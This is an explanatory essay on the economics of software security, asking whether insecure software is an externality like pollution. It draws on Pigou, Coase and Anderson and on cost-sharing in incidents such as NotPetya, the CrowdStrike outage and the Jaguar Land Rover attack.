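# Insecure software as pollution: do firms spend too little on security when others bear the harm?

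## What does it mean to call insecure software a form of pollution?

Insecure software has flaws that let an attacker steal data, stop a service or take over the computer it runs on. The companies that write software and the organisations that run it decide how much to spend on finding and fixing such flaws. When they save money by spending too little, other people often bear part of the damage. Since about 2000, economists and computer scientists have compared this with pollution, as when a factory saves the cost of treating its waste by pouring it into a river and leaves the people downstream with dirty water. If the comparison is sound, firms left to themselves will spend too little on security, and governments could borrow remedies from environmental policy.

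Economists use the term externality for a harm or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it, and that the price does not reflect. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, gives an example in *Economics*, a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*. Someone who burns a coal fire gets a warm house, while the neighbour gets the smell and ash, and everyone shares the effect of the carbon dioxide. Externalities can also be good. Published research benefits people who never paid for it, so the world gets less research than would be ideal.

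### A mill on a river

Suppose a paper mill produces four tonnes of waste a day. Each tonne it discharges costs the mill $10, because the waste clogs its own water intake, and costs the fishery and waterworks downstream a total of $50. The $10 is the private loss, the $50 is the external loss, and their sum, $60, is the social loss. The mill can filter its waste, but each further tonne is harder to remove than the last.

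| Tonne removed | Cost of removing it | Loss the mill avoids | Loss everyone avoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5 | $10 | $60 |
| Second | $30 | $10 | $60 |
| Third | $55 | $10 | $60 |
| Fourth | $90 | $10 | $60 |

The mill removes only the first tonne, because $5 of filtering saves it $10. For society as a whole, the second and third tonnes are also worth removing, but the fourth is not. So the mill spends $5 a day on filtering when the best amount would be $90. Filtering costs and losses total $185 a day under the mill's choice, compared with $150 at the best level. This is under-investment, which means spending less on prevention than would minimise the sum of prevention costs and social losses. Even at the best level, a tonne of waste still goes into the river every day. By the same reasoning, the best level of software security is well short of perfect, and breaches alone do not prove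 that anyone spent too little.

### Pigou's tax and Coase's bargain

The British economist Arthur Pigou gave the classic account of the problem in *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920. He describes a person who, while providing a paid service to a second person, harms others who cannot obtain compensation. One of his cases is factory smoke, which in large towns damaged buildings and vegetables and made people pay for extra washing, cleaning and artificial light. The factory and its customers cannot fix this by changing their contract, because the people harmed are not parties to it. The state can step in with what Pigou calls "extraordinary restraints", such as taxes, or "extraordinary encouragements", such as subsidies. In the river example, a tax of $50 a tonne would be enough. Each discharged tonne would then cost the mill $60, so it would filter three tonnes and pay the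 tax on the fourth. Economists say that such a tax internalises the external loss, meaning that the decision-maker now bears it. Pigou's own examples were duties on alcohol and on motorists, whose cars wore out the roads, but economists now call any tax set equal to the harm a Pigouvian tax.

*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) argued that economists following Pigou had misunderstood the choice they faced. Ronald Coase's point was that harm is reciprocal, since protecting the fishery hurts the mill, and that the task is to avoid the more serious harm. In his example, a doctor built a consulting room beside a confectioner's noisy machinery, and silence for the doctor meant fewer sweets for the confectioner's customers. Coase then showed that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties would reach the best outcome whoever held the legal right. Suppose the mill has the right to discharge.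 Filtering the second tonne would cost it $20 and the third $45, while removing each is worth $50 to the people downstream, so they can pay the mill to filter both and still come out ahead. They won't pay for the fourth, which would cost the mill $80 to filter. If the people downstream instead have a right to clean water, the mill filters three tonnes and pays them between $50 and $80 for permission to discharge the fourth. The legal right changes who pays whom, but the river is equally dirty either way.

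Bargaining has costs, as Coase stressed. The parties have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. In the example, the two deals are worth $35 a day in total, so nobody will make them if arranging them costs more than that. Coase expected this problem with smoke, which can affect a vast number of people. He accepted that regulation might then work better, though it has its own costs and doing nothing is sometimes cheaper.

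Rosenzweig (2013), in *Cybersecurity and the Least Cost Avoider*, applied the argument to software. Computer users accept standard terms without negotiating, know less about the code than the people who wrote it, and have no easy way to organise. Where bargaining fails like this, Rosenzweig thinks the law should place liability on the least-cost avoider, the party that could prevent the harm most cheaply. In one example, sparks from a railway set fire to hay. If a farmer can move the haystacks for $1,000 and spark arrestors would cost the railway $100,000, the farmer should act. If there are more than a hundred such farmers along the line, the railway should install the arrestors. For software, Rosenzweig's candidates are the firms that write it and the internet service providers. This is a judgement about costs that nobody had measured well, and Rosenzweig concedes that liability might slow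 innovation significantly.

### How software causes harm

Harm from insecure software involves more parties than the mill's pollution, which comes from one owner through one pipe. A vendor, the firm that makes and supplies the software, releases a program with a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use. An operator, the firm or person that runs the software, installs the program and is responsible for configuring and updating it. If the vendor learns of the flaw in time, it can issue a patch, an update that removes the vulnerability, but the patch protects only the operators that install it. An attacker who finds the flaw first, or who finds an operator that has not patched, can get in. The Blaster worm of August 2003, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, entered through vulnerabilities in operating systems. It slowed machines down and forced some to restart, according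 to Hahn and Layne-Farrar in *The Law and Economics of Software Security* (2006).

The comparison with pollution depends heavily on what the attacker does next. The attacker may harm the operator and the people who deal with it, by stealing their records, corrupting their files or emptying their accounts. Or the attacker may only want to use the operator's machine. A botnet is a set of hijacked computers that an attacker directs against others, often without the owners noticing. In a distributed denial-of-service attack, these machines all send traffic to one target at once, which overwhelms it and takes its site down. This is about as close as computing comes to pollution, because the harm falls on a target that may have no dealings with the operators of the hijacked machines.

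Many attacks need no flaw in the code, so more testing by the vendor would not prevent them. Hahn and Layne-Farrar also describe phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that looks as if it came from a bank to get the recipient to type in a password. They cite a British survey in which ninety per cent of respondents gave up their office password in exchange for a cheap pen.

The same person can occupy different positions in different attacks. A hospital that buys a records system is both the vendor's customer and the system's operator. If thieves copy a patient's file through a flaw in that system, the patient is a customer of the hospital that failed to patch the flaw but has no contract with the vendor that wrote it. If attackers hijack the hospital's computers and use them to flood an online shop on another continent, the shop is fully a third party, because it had no contract with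 anyone whose security failed.

### Two candidates for the polluter

In *Pricing Security* (2000), L. Jean Camp and Catherine Wolfram argued that security on a network is an externality, compared pricing it to pricing pollution, and proposed a market in vulnerability credits. They drew on environmental economics, and the version printed in 2004 cites both Coase and a study of trading in sulphur dioxide emissions. Camp later wrote, in *The State of Economics of Information Security* (2006), that the article had defined vulnerabilities as "tradable externalities". Anderson and Moore, in *Information Security Economics* (2007), summarise the idea with the polluter as the person who connects an insecure PC to the internet and, like someone burning a coal fire, does not face the full costs of doing so.

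In a *New York Times* column of June 2000, the economist Hal Varian discussed how attackers had used hijacked machines to flood several well-known websites earlier that year. Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) took up his explanation that a computer user might happily spend $100 on anti-virus software to protect the machine, but would be unlikely to spend even $1 to stop it being used against Amazon or Microsoft. Anderson compared this with an overgrazed common. When one of a hundred peasants adds a sheep, that peasant gets nearly all the benefit and the other ninety-nine each lose a little grass, so the flock grows until the grass is gone. Varian proposed charging the operators of the networks that the flood came from, since they could press their users to install protection or include it in the subscription.

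People often date security economics from Anderson's 2001 paper, as Anderson later remarked in *Security Economics*, but that paper does not use pollution as its comparison. *The Economics of Information Security*, which Anderson and Moore published in *Science* in 2006, called network insecurity "somewhat like air pollution or traffic congestion". The qualifier "somewhat" is worth keeping. Anderson repeated the line, slightly altered, in the textbook and added that people who try to do things properly suffer from the carelessness of others.

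In *Information Security and Externalities* (2007), security technologist Bruce Schneier blames the vendor. A vendor weighs the cost of secure software (more developers, fewer features, a later release) against its own costs from insecure software (patches, occasional bad press, perhaps some lost sales). It leaves out what its buyers spend on security products, consultants and recovery. Schneier calls those costs an externality and wants liability law to make the vendor bear part of them. The essay never mentions pollution, but its argument is similar.

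Schneier uses the word more loosely than economists usually do. In his account, the people who lose are software buyers, who are parties to the sale. If they knew how insecure a product was, they could refuse it or insist on a lower price, and the vendor would lose revenue. Schneier argues that buyers cannot tell good security from bad and are often locked in to one supplier. That may well be right, but a market whose customers are badly informed or have little choice can fail without harming outsiders. Anderson explains vendors' behaviour in much the same way. Being first matters so much in software that "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" is a rational policy, and customers who cannot judge quality will not pay for it. Hahn and Layne-Farrar, whose research Microsoft helped to fund, are less convinced that the market fails badly, and suggest that business users in particular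 may have fairly strong incentives to take reasonable precautions.

The phrase "software pollution" covers two complaints: that careless computer owners harm strangers, and that careless vendors harm their customers. Coase's point about reciprocity applies because any of several parties could have prevented a flood of botnet traffic. The vendor left a flaw, the owner did not patch it, a network carried the traffic, and an attacker chose to send it. Calling one of them the polluter is a claim about who should pay, and charging the wrong party may achieve little. A tax on vendors for every flaw would not make owners install last year's patch, and a tax on owners would fall partly on people who don't know what their computers are doing.

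### When the comparison would be exact

The mill is a simple case because its victims are strangers, anyone can see where the waste comes from, the damage rises steadily with the amount discharged, and nobody means to hurt the fishery. If insecure software had all four features, it would be pollution in the strict sense, and the standard remedies would apply with little change.

Pigou explained why it matters that the victims are strangers. When a landowner preserves game and rabbits overrun the neighbouring farm, he wrote, the landowner does not pay for the harm unless the farmer is his tenant, in which case the rent adjusts to compensate the farmer. In principle, a software customer is in a similar position to the tenant, since the price of the product could reflect the risk. The online shop under attack from a hospital's computers makes no payment to the hospital that could be adjusted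 to compensate it.

A tax or a lawsuit also needs an identifiable source. An inspector can measure what comes out of the mill's pipe. Traffic in a denial-of-service attack arrives from many machines, which is partly why it is hard to stop, and each machine has an owner, a network provider and a set of vendors behind it. Pollution such as sulphur dioxide can be measured in tonnes, but Camp and Wolfram had to define and classify vulnerabilities before they could propose trading in them.

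A single tax rate can work for the mill because every tonne in the river does the same $50 of damage, so each tonne removed saves $50. A flaw in a program may do no harm for years and then, once an attacker learns of it, harm thousands of operators in the same week. Removing flaws also does not reduce the danger in simple proportion to the number removed. Anderson imagines a product with a million bugs, each so obscure that a lone attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds just one. A defender who tests for ten thousand times as long will find many bugs but will most probably miss that one.

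Insecure software also differs from pollution in that attackers intend harm and choose their targets, while waste flows downstream. Rosenzweig points out that a firewall may divert an attack to someone less well protected, whereas a filter on a factory pipe does not send the waste to another town. Some software failures involve no attacker, however. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled more than 8.5 million Windows computers, and nearly 7,000 flights were cancelled. Schneier's weblog files the episode under "externalities". The outage resembled an industrial spill in that nobody intended the harm, but it affected CrowdStrike's own customers, including airlines, as well as outsiders such as stranded passengers.

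## Who bears the losses when software fails?

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 caused losses for CrowdStrike, its customers and stranded passengers. For the comparison with pollution, who bears the losses matters more than their total size, because only CrowdStrike's own share gives it a reason to test the next update more carefully.

Few published accounts show how losses are divided between the company responsible and everyone else. Listed companies have to tell investors about their own large costs, but nobody has to add up what their customers and third parties lost. Many totals also mix real losses with money that only changed hands.

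### Lost sales and real losses

Hahn and Layne-Farrar illustrate the difference between a firm's loss and society's loss with an online bookseller that an attack knocks offline for an hour. Some customers wait and buy from the same shop later, so it loses nothing on them. Others buy the same book from a competitor, so the bookseller loses a sale but the economy as a whole loses nothing. A missed sale is a loss to society only if the customer never buys the book, perhaps because they needed it that day.

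Suppose the outage costs the bookseller $10,000 in profit on sales that go to competitors, plus $2,000 to restore its network, for a private loss of $12,000. The competitors are $10,000 better off, so the social loss is only $2,000, plus whatever trouble customers had finding another shop. The $10,000 is a transfer, meaning money that changes hands without anything being used up or destroyed. The bookseller may spend too much on security because most of the loss it wants to avoid is its competitors' gain, whereas the paper mill spent too little on filters because it ignored $50 of every $60 of damage.

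In the spring of 2025, a cyberattack stopped online orders at Marks & Spencer, a British retailer, for more than six weeks. The company expected the attack to reduce its operating profit by about £300 million before insurance and other savings. That summer Next, a rival clothing chain, told investors that disruption at a major competitor had helped its own sales. An estimate of the cost to Britain would have to subtract the gains of Next and other shops from Marks & Spencer's loss.

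Early estimates of the damage from computer attacks are also doubtful for simpler reasons. Hahn and Layne-Farrar recall that in 1988 the *Los Angeles Times* put the damage from one of the first worms at about $97 million, while the court that tried its author put it at $150,000. For years the main American source was a survey that the Computer Security Institute ran with help from the FBI. Only 700 of the 5,000 organisations approached in 2005 replied. The respondents were technical staff, who knew what it cost to clean up the machines but had little idea what the attack had cost the business or its customers.

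### Four large incidents

NotPetya, which Russian military intelligence released on 27 June 2017, is the best measured of the large attacks. To paralyse Ukrainian organisations, the attackers hid it in M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian companies used for tax returns. It looked like ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands money to unlock them, but its makers had not kept the keys, so paying was useless. It spread from Ukrainian subsidiaries to the worldwide networks of multinational companies. Microsoft had already issued a patch for the flaw that helped it spread, but NotPetya could take passwords from one unpatched computer and use them to enter patched ones.

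*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, identified eight listed companies that NotPetya hit directly and whose trading partners could be traced. The eight companies reported total costs of $1.8 billion. The drug maker Merck lost $670 million, FedEx $400 million and the shipping line Maersk $300 million. Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days.

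To measure the attack's cost to other firms, Crosignani and his colleagues identified 233 customers of the eight companies. They compared the change in each customer's profits with the change at firms of similar size in the same industry and country that did not buy from any of the eight. Their illustration is two American makers of medical equipment, one that ships with Maersk and one that uses Evergreen, a shipping line that NotPetya did not hit. If the two firms' profits moved together until 2017 and then diverged, the attack is the likely reason. The customers' annual operating profit fell by 1.3 per cent of their assets relative to the comparison group, which is a quarter of the usual level in the sample. That came to $7.3 billion, four times the losses the eight companies reported.

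The damage did not spread much further. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant effect on the customers' own customers or on 320 suppliers of the eight companies. The suppliers could often still deliver their goods or sell them elsewhere. Among the direct customers, those with at least five suppliers in the affected firm's industry maintained their profits, while those with four or fewer bore the losses.

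The ratio of four to one could be too low or too high. It leaves out hospitals, government agencies, unlisted companies and firms in Ukraine, the country hit hardest. But the method measures the gap between affected customers and their competitors. If the equipment maker that shipped with Evergreen picked up orders that its rival could not fill, the gap includes its gain as well as its rival's loss, and part of the $7.3 billion is a transfer, like the bookseller's missing sales. Crosignani and his colleagues call their figure conservative, but this comparison cannot separate output that nobody produced from orders that went to a competitor.

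The ratio also depends on which firm is making the decision. When Maersk decides how well to protect its network, its private loss is $300 million and the external loss is what its customers suffer. For the small company behind M.E.Doc, nearly all of the $9.1 billion was external, and it could never have paid that much. Merck's insurers covered part of its loss. They first refused, arguing that the policies excluded acts of war, but a New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023 and the last insurers settled in January 2024. A firm that can pass its loss to an insurer has less reason to be careful, unless careless firms pay higher premiums.

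In the CrowdStrike outage, customers bore the largest measured losses. Parametrix, which insures against cloud failures, estimated that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly, and expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20 per cent of that. The estimate does not include the time that airline passengers lost. Delta Air Lines put its own loss at about $500 million and sued CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike offered its customers extra products and more flexible terms, which it expected to reduce its revenue by about $60 million over the following two quarters.

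Customers lost far more than CrowdStrike's forecast loss of $60 million, but less than the roughly $9 billion that the company's market value fell on the day of the outage, when its shares dropped by 11 per cent. The shares fell further in the following weeks but recovered by early 2025, and measured a year after the outage, the private loss was a small fraction of the customers' loss. Neither the forecast nor the first-day fall is a sound basis for a ratio between the two losses, because the forecast left out legal costs and the first-day fall reflected some fears that did not come true.

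The attack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), one of Britain's largest manufacturers, began in late August 2025. The company shut down its computer systems, production stopped for several weeks, and suppliers faced cancelled or delayed orders. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a non-profit body that grades cyber events by the financial damage they do, estimated the cost to the United Kingdom at £1.9 billion, within a modelled range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. More than 5,000 organisations lost money, and the Centre thought it was the most economically damaging cyber event the country had experienced. A loose group of cybercriminals claimed responsibility, but investigators now believe Russians were behind the attack, according to The Star's *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (2026).

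BBC News reported that the Centre expected JLR to bear more than half of the cost, with the rest falling on its supply chain and local businesses. The external loss would then be smaller than the private loss, whereas in NotPetya it was four times as large. The harm also spread to JLR's suppliers, whereas NotPetya's spread to Maersk's customers. Maersk's customers could not do without shipping, while its suppliers could sell to someone else. JLR's customers could wait for a car or buy another make, but a supplier that makes parts for one model of Range Rover has no other buyer for them.

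The £1.9 billion is a modelled estimate from October 2025, when the factories were still restarting, and the Centre warned that it was sensitive to the date of full recovery. It also covers only Britain. When a driver bought a German car instead, Britain lost a sale, but for the world as a whole most of that loss is a transfer. The British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to JLR to help it support its suppliers. Taxpayers would lose money only if JLR failed to repay, so the £1.5 billion should not be added to the total.

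Thieves took tokens worth about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange, on 29 October 2026. According to Reuters' *Binance says ‘withdrawal recovery work’ complete after $6.3bn crypto heist* (2026), the exchange stopped all withdrawals for two days, and customers withdrew a net $4.7 billion when it first reopened. Binance was absorbing the whole loss and had already replaced 98 per cent of the missing assets, according to *Binance co-CEO says customers won't lose a dime after massive $6B heist* (Altus, 2026). Part of the money came from Binance's emergency reserve for protecting users. On 31 October, 7,499 bitcoin left this reserve, about half its holdings, according to *Binance SAFU Fund Is Half Spent After the Hack* (Stone, 2026). At early November prices, that bitcoin was worth roughly $580 million, less than a tenth of the amount stolen, so most of the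 replacement money must have come from elsewhere.

The final loss should be smaller than $6.3 billion. EconoTimes' *Binance Puts Breach Impact at $6.3 Billion, Including Frozen Assets* (2026) notes that the total includes assets the thieves can no longer move. The companies that issue the tokens froze these assets remotely, and Reuters puts their value at $2.85 billion. If Binance recovers all of them, it will have lost about $3.5 billion. That is close to the $3.28 billion that the tracing firm Elliptic believed the attackers still controlled, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Records $4.72 Billion in Net Withdrawals After Reopening* (2026).

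Customers seem to have lost little beyond two days' access to their money, though the evidence for this comes mostly from Binance itself. Few people would count the thieves' gain as a benefit to society, especially since the FBI attributes this theft to North Korea, although strict accounting might treat the stolen billions as a transfer to the thieves.

| Incident | Cost to the firm that failed | Cost to its customers | Cost to others | External loss for each unit of private loss |
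|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | $1.8 billion at eight listed companies, partly insured | $7.3 billion | No significant loss at listed suppliers; Ukrainian and unlisted firms not counted | About 4 |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | About $60 million in forecast revenue, plus legal and other costs | $5.4 billion at Fortune 500 firms | Passengers and patients not counted | No reliable figure |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | More than half of £1.9 billion | Dealers' losses included in the total; car buyers' delays not counted | Most of the remainder, at suppliers and local businesses | Below 1 |
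| Binance, 2026 | About $3.5 billion if it recovers all frozen assets | Two days without withdrawals | Not counted | Near 0 in money |

Much of this variation comes from what the failing firm owed to the people it harmed. Binance's customers had deposited tokens and could demand the same tokens back, so Binance bore the loss almost at once. A manufacturer whose parts are stuck in a port has a much weaker claim on the shipping line for a month of lost production. The harm at Binance was highly concentrated in the sense that it fell on the firm itself, which had a strong financial reason to prevent the theft but still failed to do so. The case shows that a firm can suffer an enormous breach without any large externality, though it does not prove that Binance spent too little on security.

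### Harm to people outside the contract

None of these totals includes the cost of harm to health. On 1 May 2021, ransomware struck a group of four hospitals in San Diego. In *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, Dameff and colleagues (2023) studied two emergency departments that belonged to a different organisation and whose computers were working normally. They compared the four weeks before the attack with the four weeks after it began.

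The average number of patients a day at the two departments rose from 218 to 251, and ambulance arrivals over the four weeks rose from 1,741 to 2,354. The median wait rose from 21 minutes to 31, and the number of people who left without seeing a doctor rose from 158 to 360. Confirmed strokes rose from 22 to 47, presumably because ambulances were bringing in patients who would otherwise have gone to the hospitals under attack. The study covers one attack and two departments, with no comparison group in another city, but such a sudden change is hard to explain without the attack. The study did not measure whether patients died or recovered more slowly as a result.

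The neighbouring departments and their usual patients were third parties, like the fishery below the paper mill. Scripps Health, the group that the attackers hit, reported $112.7 million in losses, mostly lost revenue and the rest extra costs. Some of that revenue was transferred to the hospitals that treated its patients, so Scripps's figure overstates that part of the social loss. It also leaves out the longer waits at the neighbouring departments.

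*The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), a report by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, describes several cases in which harm spread beyond the original victim. It estimates that malicious cyber activity cost the American economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016, very roughly 0.3 to 0.6 per cent of national output. The Council concluded from the theory of externalities that firms under-invest in security. Its cases illustrate this but do not measure the size of the shortfall.

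Home Depot's 2014 breach comes closest to a full account of who bears the losses. Hackers used a supplier's login to enter the retailer's payment systems and took the details of about 56 million cards. By 2017 Home Depot had lost roughly $300 million. The banks and credit unions that had issued the cards had to replace them and refund fraudulent purchases, which cost about $440 million by a credit union association's estimate of $8 a card. These figures suggest that card issuers lost about $1.50 for every dollar Home Depot lost. The true ratio was lower, because Home Depot later paid settlements that covered part of the issuers' losses. The association behind the $8 estimate also represented some of the institutions seeking compensation.

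A smaller case shows that the division of losses can depend on when they are counted. After criminals obtained records from the data broker ChoicePoint and opened fraudulent accounts, banks lost about $2 million and ChoicePoint spent about $2 million notifying the people affected, according to Hahn and Layne-Farrar. In 2006 ChoicePoint agreed to pay a $10 million penalty and $5 million in compensation for consumers to settle charges brought by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator. The settlement raised ChoicePoint's share of the measured cost from about half to most of it.

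A breach can also harm a firm's competitors. In September 2017 the credit bureau Equifax announced that attackers had taken more than 140 million people's records. Over the next seven trading days the shares of its two main rivals, TransUnion and Experian, fell by more than 18 per cent relative to the market. The shares of a group of four financial companies with links to Equifax fell by over nine per cent. The Council of Economic Advisers suggests that investors expected new regulation and expected consumers to block access to their credit files at all three bureaus. Only some of this would be a social loss, because regulation that made the bureaus handle data more carefully could lower their shareholders' profits while benefiting everyone else.

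The Council's cases also include a botnet attack, the kind of harm closest to pollution. In October 2016 attackers used Mirai, a botnet of internet-connected devices with factory-set passwords, to flood Dyn, a company that helped direct traffic to websites. People had trouble reaching Twitter, Amazon, Netflix and Spotify for much of the day. The Council says manufacturers of such devices commonly cut costs by leaving out security. The damage was probably smaller than one might expect from an outage at such well-known sites, since a shopper who could not reach Amazon at noon could order the same goods that evening.

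### What a breach costs the firm itself

The other half of the calculation is the private loss, which researchers often estimate from share prices when the company is listed. They take the return on the company's shares over a few days after news of a breach, subtract the return on the market as a whole, and attribute the remainder, called the abnormal return, to the news. In principle this captures everything investors expect the breach to cost the company, from legal fees to lost customers. The method works badly for a single company because other news also moves its share price. Sony's shares rose during the attack on its film studio in 2014, although the attack clearly cost the company money. Much of this noise cancels out when researchers average over many breaches.

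In 2003, Katherine Campbell and colleagues published an early study of how share prices responded to security breaches, using breaches that became public between 1995 and 2000. According to Hahn and Layne-Farrar's summary, Campbell's team found a highly significant fall in share prices when intruders had gained access to confidential data, and no significant change otherwise. Viruses that slowed down thousands of offices did not seem to alter what investors thought a company was worth. eBay also appeared to lose little when hackers took its site down in 2000; its chief executive said that even on extreme assumptions it had lost no more than $50,000 in revenue.

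The Council of Economic Advisers used a larger sample of 290 events at 186 firms, found by searching news headlines from January 2000 to January 2017. On average, the firms lost 0.8 per cent of their market value in the week after the news. Investors seem to have grown more attentive. The average fall was 0.5 per cent before 2014, which could easily have been chance, and 1.0 per cent from 2014, which was clearly distinguishable from zero.

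The average event cost a firm $498 million, but the median event cost only $15 million. A few very large events account for most of firms' losses, so a manager who looks at a typical breach will see a modest expense. These figures cover firms large enough to make the financial news, with a median market value of $12 billion. The Council also cites a survey of small businesses, which found an average cost of just over $7,000, about 0.3 per cent of the median surveyed firm's revenue.

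The Council also divided the events by type:

| Type of event | Number of events | Average fall in market value |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of intellectual property | 5 | 6.32% |
| Denial of service | 5 | 2.41% |
| Malware | 15 | 2.37% |
| Headline names a hostile state | 14 | 1.11% |
| Fraud | 56 | 0.69% |
| Theft of personal data | 35 | 0.56% |
| Other | 156 | 0.33% |

Some of these groups are far too small to support firm conclusions, but their order is suggestive. Shareholders lost most when someone stole a company's designs and business plans. Much of this loss is a transfer, because a competitor gains what the victim loses. SolarWorld, a German maker of solar panels, lost 35 per cent of its market value after American prosecutors announced in 2014 that Chinese hackers had stolen its files. The company said the theft had helped its Chinese competitors speed up their production. Such theft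 does real harm to society if it discourages research, but less than the fall in the victim's shares suggests. Shareholders lost much less when thieves took the personal data of customers and employees, which the Council explains by saying that this theft "mainly represents an externality". If that is right, firms have the strongest reasons to guard their own designs and plans, whose theft harms society less than it harms them, and weaker reasons to guard the personal data of others.

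*Risk Management, Firm Reputation, and the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms* (Kamiya et al., 2021) found that attacks exposing consumers' financial information caused significant losses to shareholders, well above the companies' direct expenses. That fits Campbell's result better than the Council's. The results may differ partly because of definitions, since Campbell's "confidential" data included trade secrets as well as customer files, and a stolen card number worries investors more than a stolen email address. Shares in the eight companies that NotPetya hit directly fell by about 5 per cent around the time the companies disclosed the damage, which suggests that investors take a long stoppage more seriously than most data thefts.

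All these studies concern the organisation that the attackers broke into. Telang and Wattal (2007), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price*, instead studied vendors, using 147 announcements between 1999 and 2004 that a product contained a vulnerability. The vendor's shares fell by about 0.6 per cent on average, or some $860 million, because many of the vendors were very large. The fall was greater when the flaw was severe, when the vendor had no patch ready, and when the vendor was small or had strong competitors. So vendors bear some cost when flaws in their products become public, even if users suffer most of the attacks. However, the study measured share prices over a very short period, and a fall that reversed within a month would give vendors less reason to improve security.

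*Examining the Costs and Causes of Cyber Incidents* (Romanosky, 2016) used a commercial database of more than 12,000 incidents, some with recorded costs, rather than share prices. A typical incident cost less than $200,000, or 0.4 per cent of the firm's annual revenue, which was about as much as the firm spent on information security in a year. By comparison, retailers lose about 1.3 per cent of revenue to shoplifting, employee theft and similar causes. Romanosky concluded that most firms have little financial reason to spend much more on security than they do. The Council found much larger losses, partly because it studied incidents that had made the news and partly because share prices reflect costs that never appear on an invoice. Industry surveys disagree just as widely. The two that the Council compares with its own results reported average costs of $2.7 million and $21 million.

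Equifax is the main exception to the finding that investors usually react little to the theft of personal data. Its shares fell by 41 per cent relative to the market in seven trading days, because collecting such data is its business and the breach put that business at risk. Most of the people whose records it lost were not its customers, so they could not respond by buying less from it. Equifax sells its reports mainly to lenders, and a person who has borrowed money cannot easily keep their details out of its files. Investors were reacting to what lenders, regulators and courts might do to Equifax.

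## Do customers make vendors pay for poor security?

Many victims of bad security are customers who can take their business elsewhere, unlike most of the people in Equifax's files. Delta can drop CrowdStrike, and someone buying a webcam can choose another brand. Whether this makes the vendor bear its customers' losses depends on what buyers know and what alternatives they have.

### One flaw, three outcomes

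Suppose a vendor sells a program to 100,000 customers. The program has a flaw that will cost each of them $100, or $10 million in all, and the vendor can remove it before release for $5 million.

If buyers can see the difference, each will pay up to $100 more for the fixed version. The vendor can raise its price by $70, collect an extra $7 million and gain $2 million after paying for the fix. If it leaves the flaw in while a competitor sells a program without it, the vendor must charge about $100 less than the competitor or lose customers. Either way, the customers' losses affect the vendor's profit, much as Pigou's landowner pays for the damage done by rabbits by accepting a lower rent from the tenant. The harm is not an externality, because the price reflects it.

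If buyers cannot tell the secure version from the flawed one, they pay the same for either. Fixing the flaw costs $5 million and adds no revenue, so the vendor leaves it in place, at least until its reputation starts to suffer.

Now suppose the $10 million loss falls on strangers, because attackers use the flaw to hijack customers' computers and flood other companies' websites with traffic. The vendor would need $50 from each customer to cover the fix. Customers who fully understand the flaw may still refuse to pay, since the fix saves them nothing.

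Many flaws harm both customers and strangers. If customers bear $6 million of the loss and strangers $4 million, informed buyers will pay up to $60 each, and the vendor will fix the flaw even though nobody has paid on the strangers' behalf. If customers bear only $4 million, they will pay at most $40 each, and the vendor will leave the flaw unfixed. The economist Eli Dourado builds part of the sceptical argument in *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure?* (2012) on the first case. Dourado calls an external benefit "inframarginal" when private motives already deliver it, so that it gives no reason for a subsidy or a rule. For example, the people downstream gain $50 when the mill removes its first tonne of waste, but the mill would have removed it anyway.

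A business can also have a reason to limit the harm that one of its customers does to another. Dourado gives the example of a smoky bar. Smokers and non-smokers cannot bargain over every cigarette, but the owner sells drinks to both groups and earns most by choosing the smoking rule with the greatest total value to them. An internet provider is in a similar position when one customer's infected computer slows the connection for others. The provider has less reason to protect a shop on another continent that pays it nothing.

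### Why buyers cannot tell

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how a market can break down when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Suppose half the used cars on offer are sound and worth $10,000, and half are "lemons", or bad cars, worth $4,000. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will pay about $7,000. Owners of sound cars refuse to sell at that price, so only lemons are left, and the price falls to $4,000.

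Moore and Anderson (2011) argue in *Economics and Internet Security* that any vendor can call its product secure, but buyers who cannot check the claim will not pay extra for it. Vendors therefore spend on marketing instead of engineering.

Hahn and Layne-Farrar point out that the model needs some adjustment for software. Every copy of a program is identical, so the lemons are whole products, such as the less secure of two word processors. This makes the problem easier in one way, because a single good test informs everyone who might buy the program, while a mechanic who inspects a used car learns only about that car. But the problem is also harder because the seller of a car often knows what is wrong with it, while a software vendor knows how carefully it has tested its program but not which flaws remain. Publishing the code does little for ordinary buyers, because one common type of flaw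 can consist of four innocent-looking lines among hundreds.

Independent testers could tell customers how secure products are, if the testers had good reason to be accurate. Companies that sell security products gain from exaggerating the danger. Common Criteria, the main certification scheme, rates the security of products, but Moore and Anderson say vendors have repeatedly gamed it. Hahn and Layne-Farrar cite a laboratory for banking software as a promising sign, but it certified only one product in its first three years.

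### Other obstacles to the price signal

Vendors would face pressure to release early even if buyers were better informed. Many programs become more useful as more people use them, so an early lead can decide who wins the market. A company building a platform also needs outside developers to write programs for it, and strict security makes their work harder. Moore and Anderson expect such a company to neglect security at first and add it once the company dominates the market. A well-informed buyer may still sensibly choose an insecure platform because everyone else uses it.

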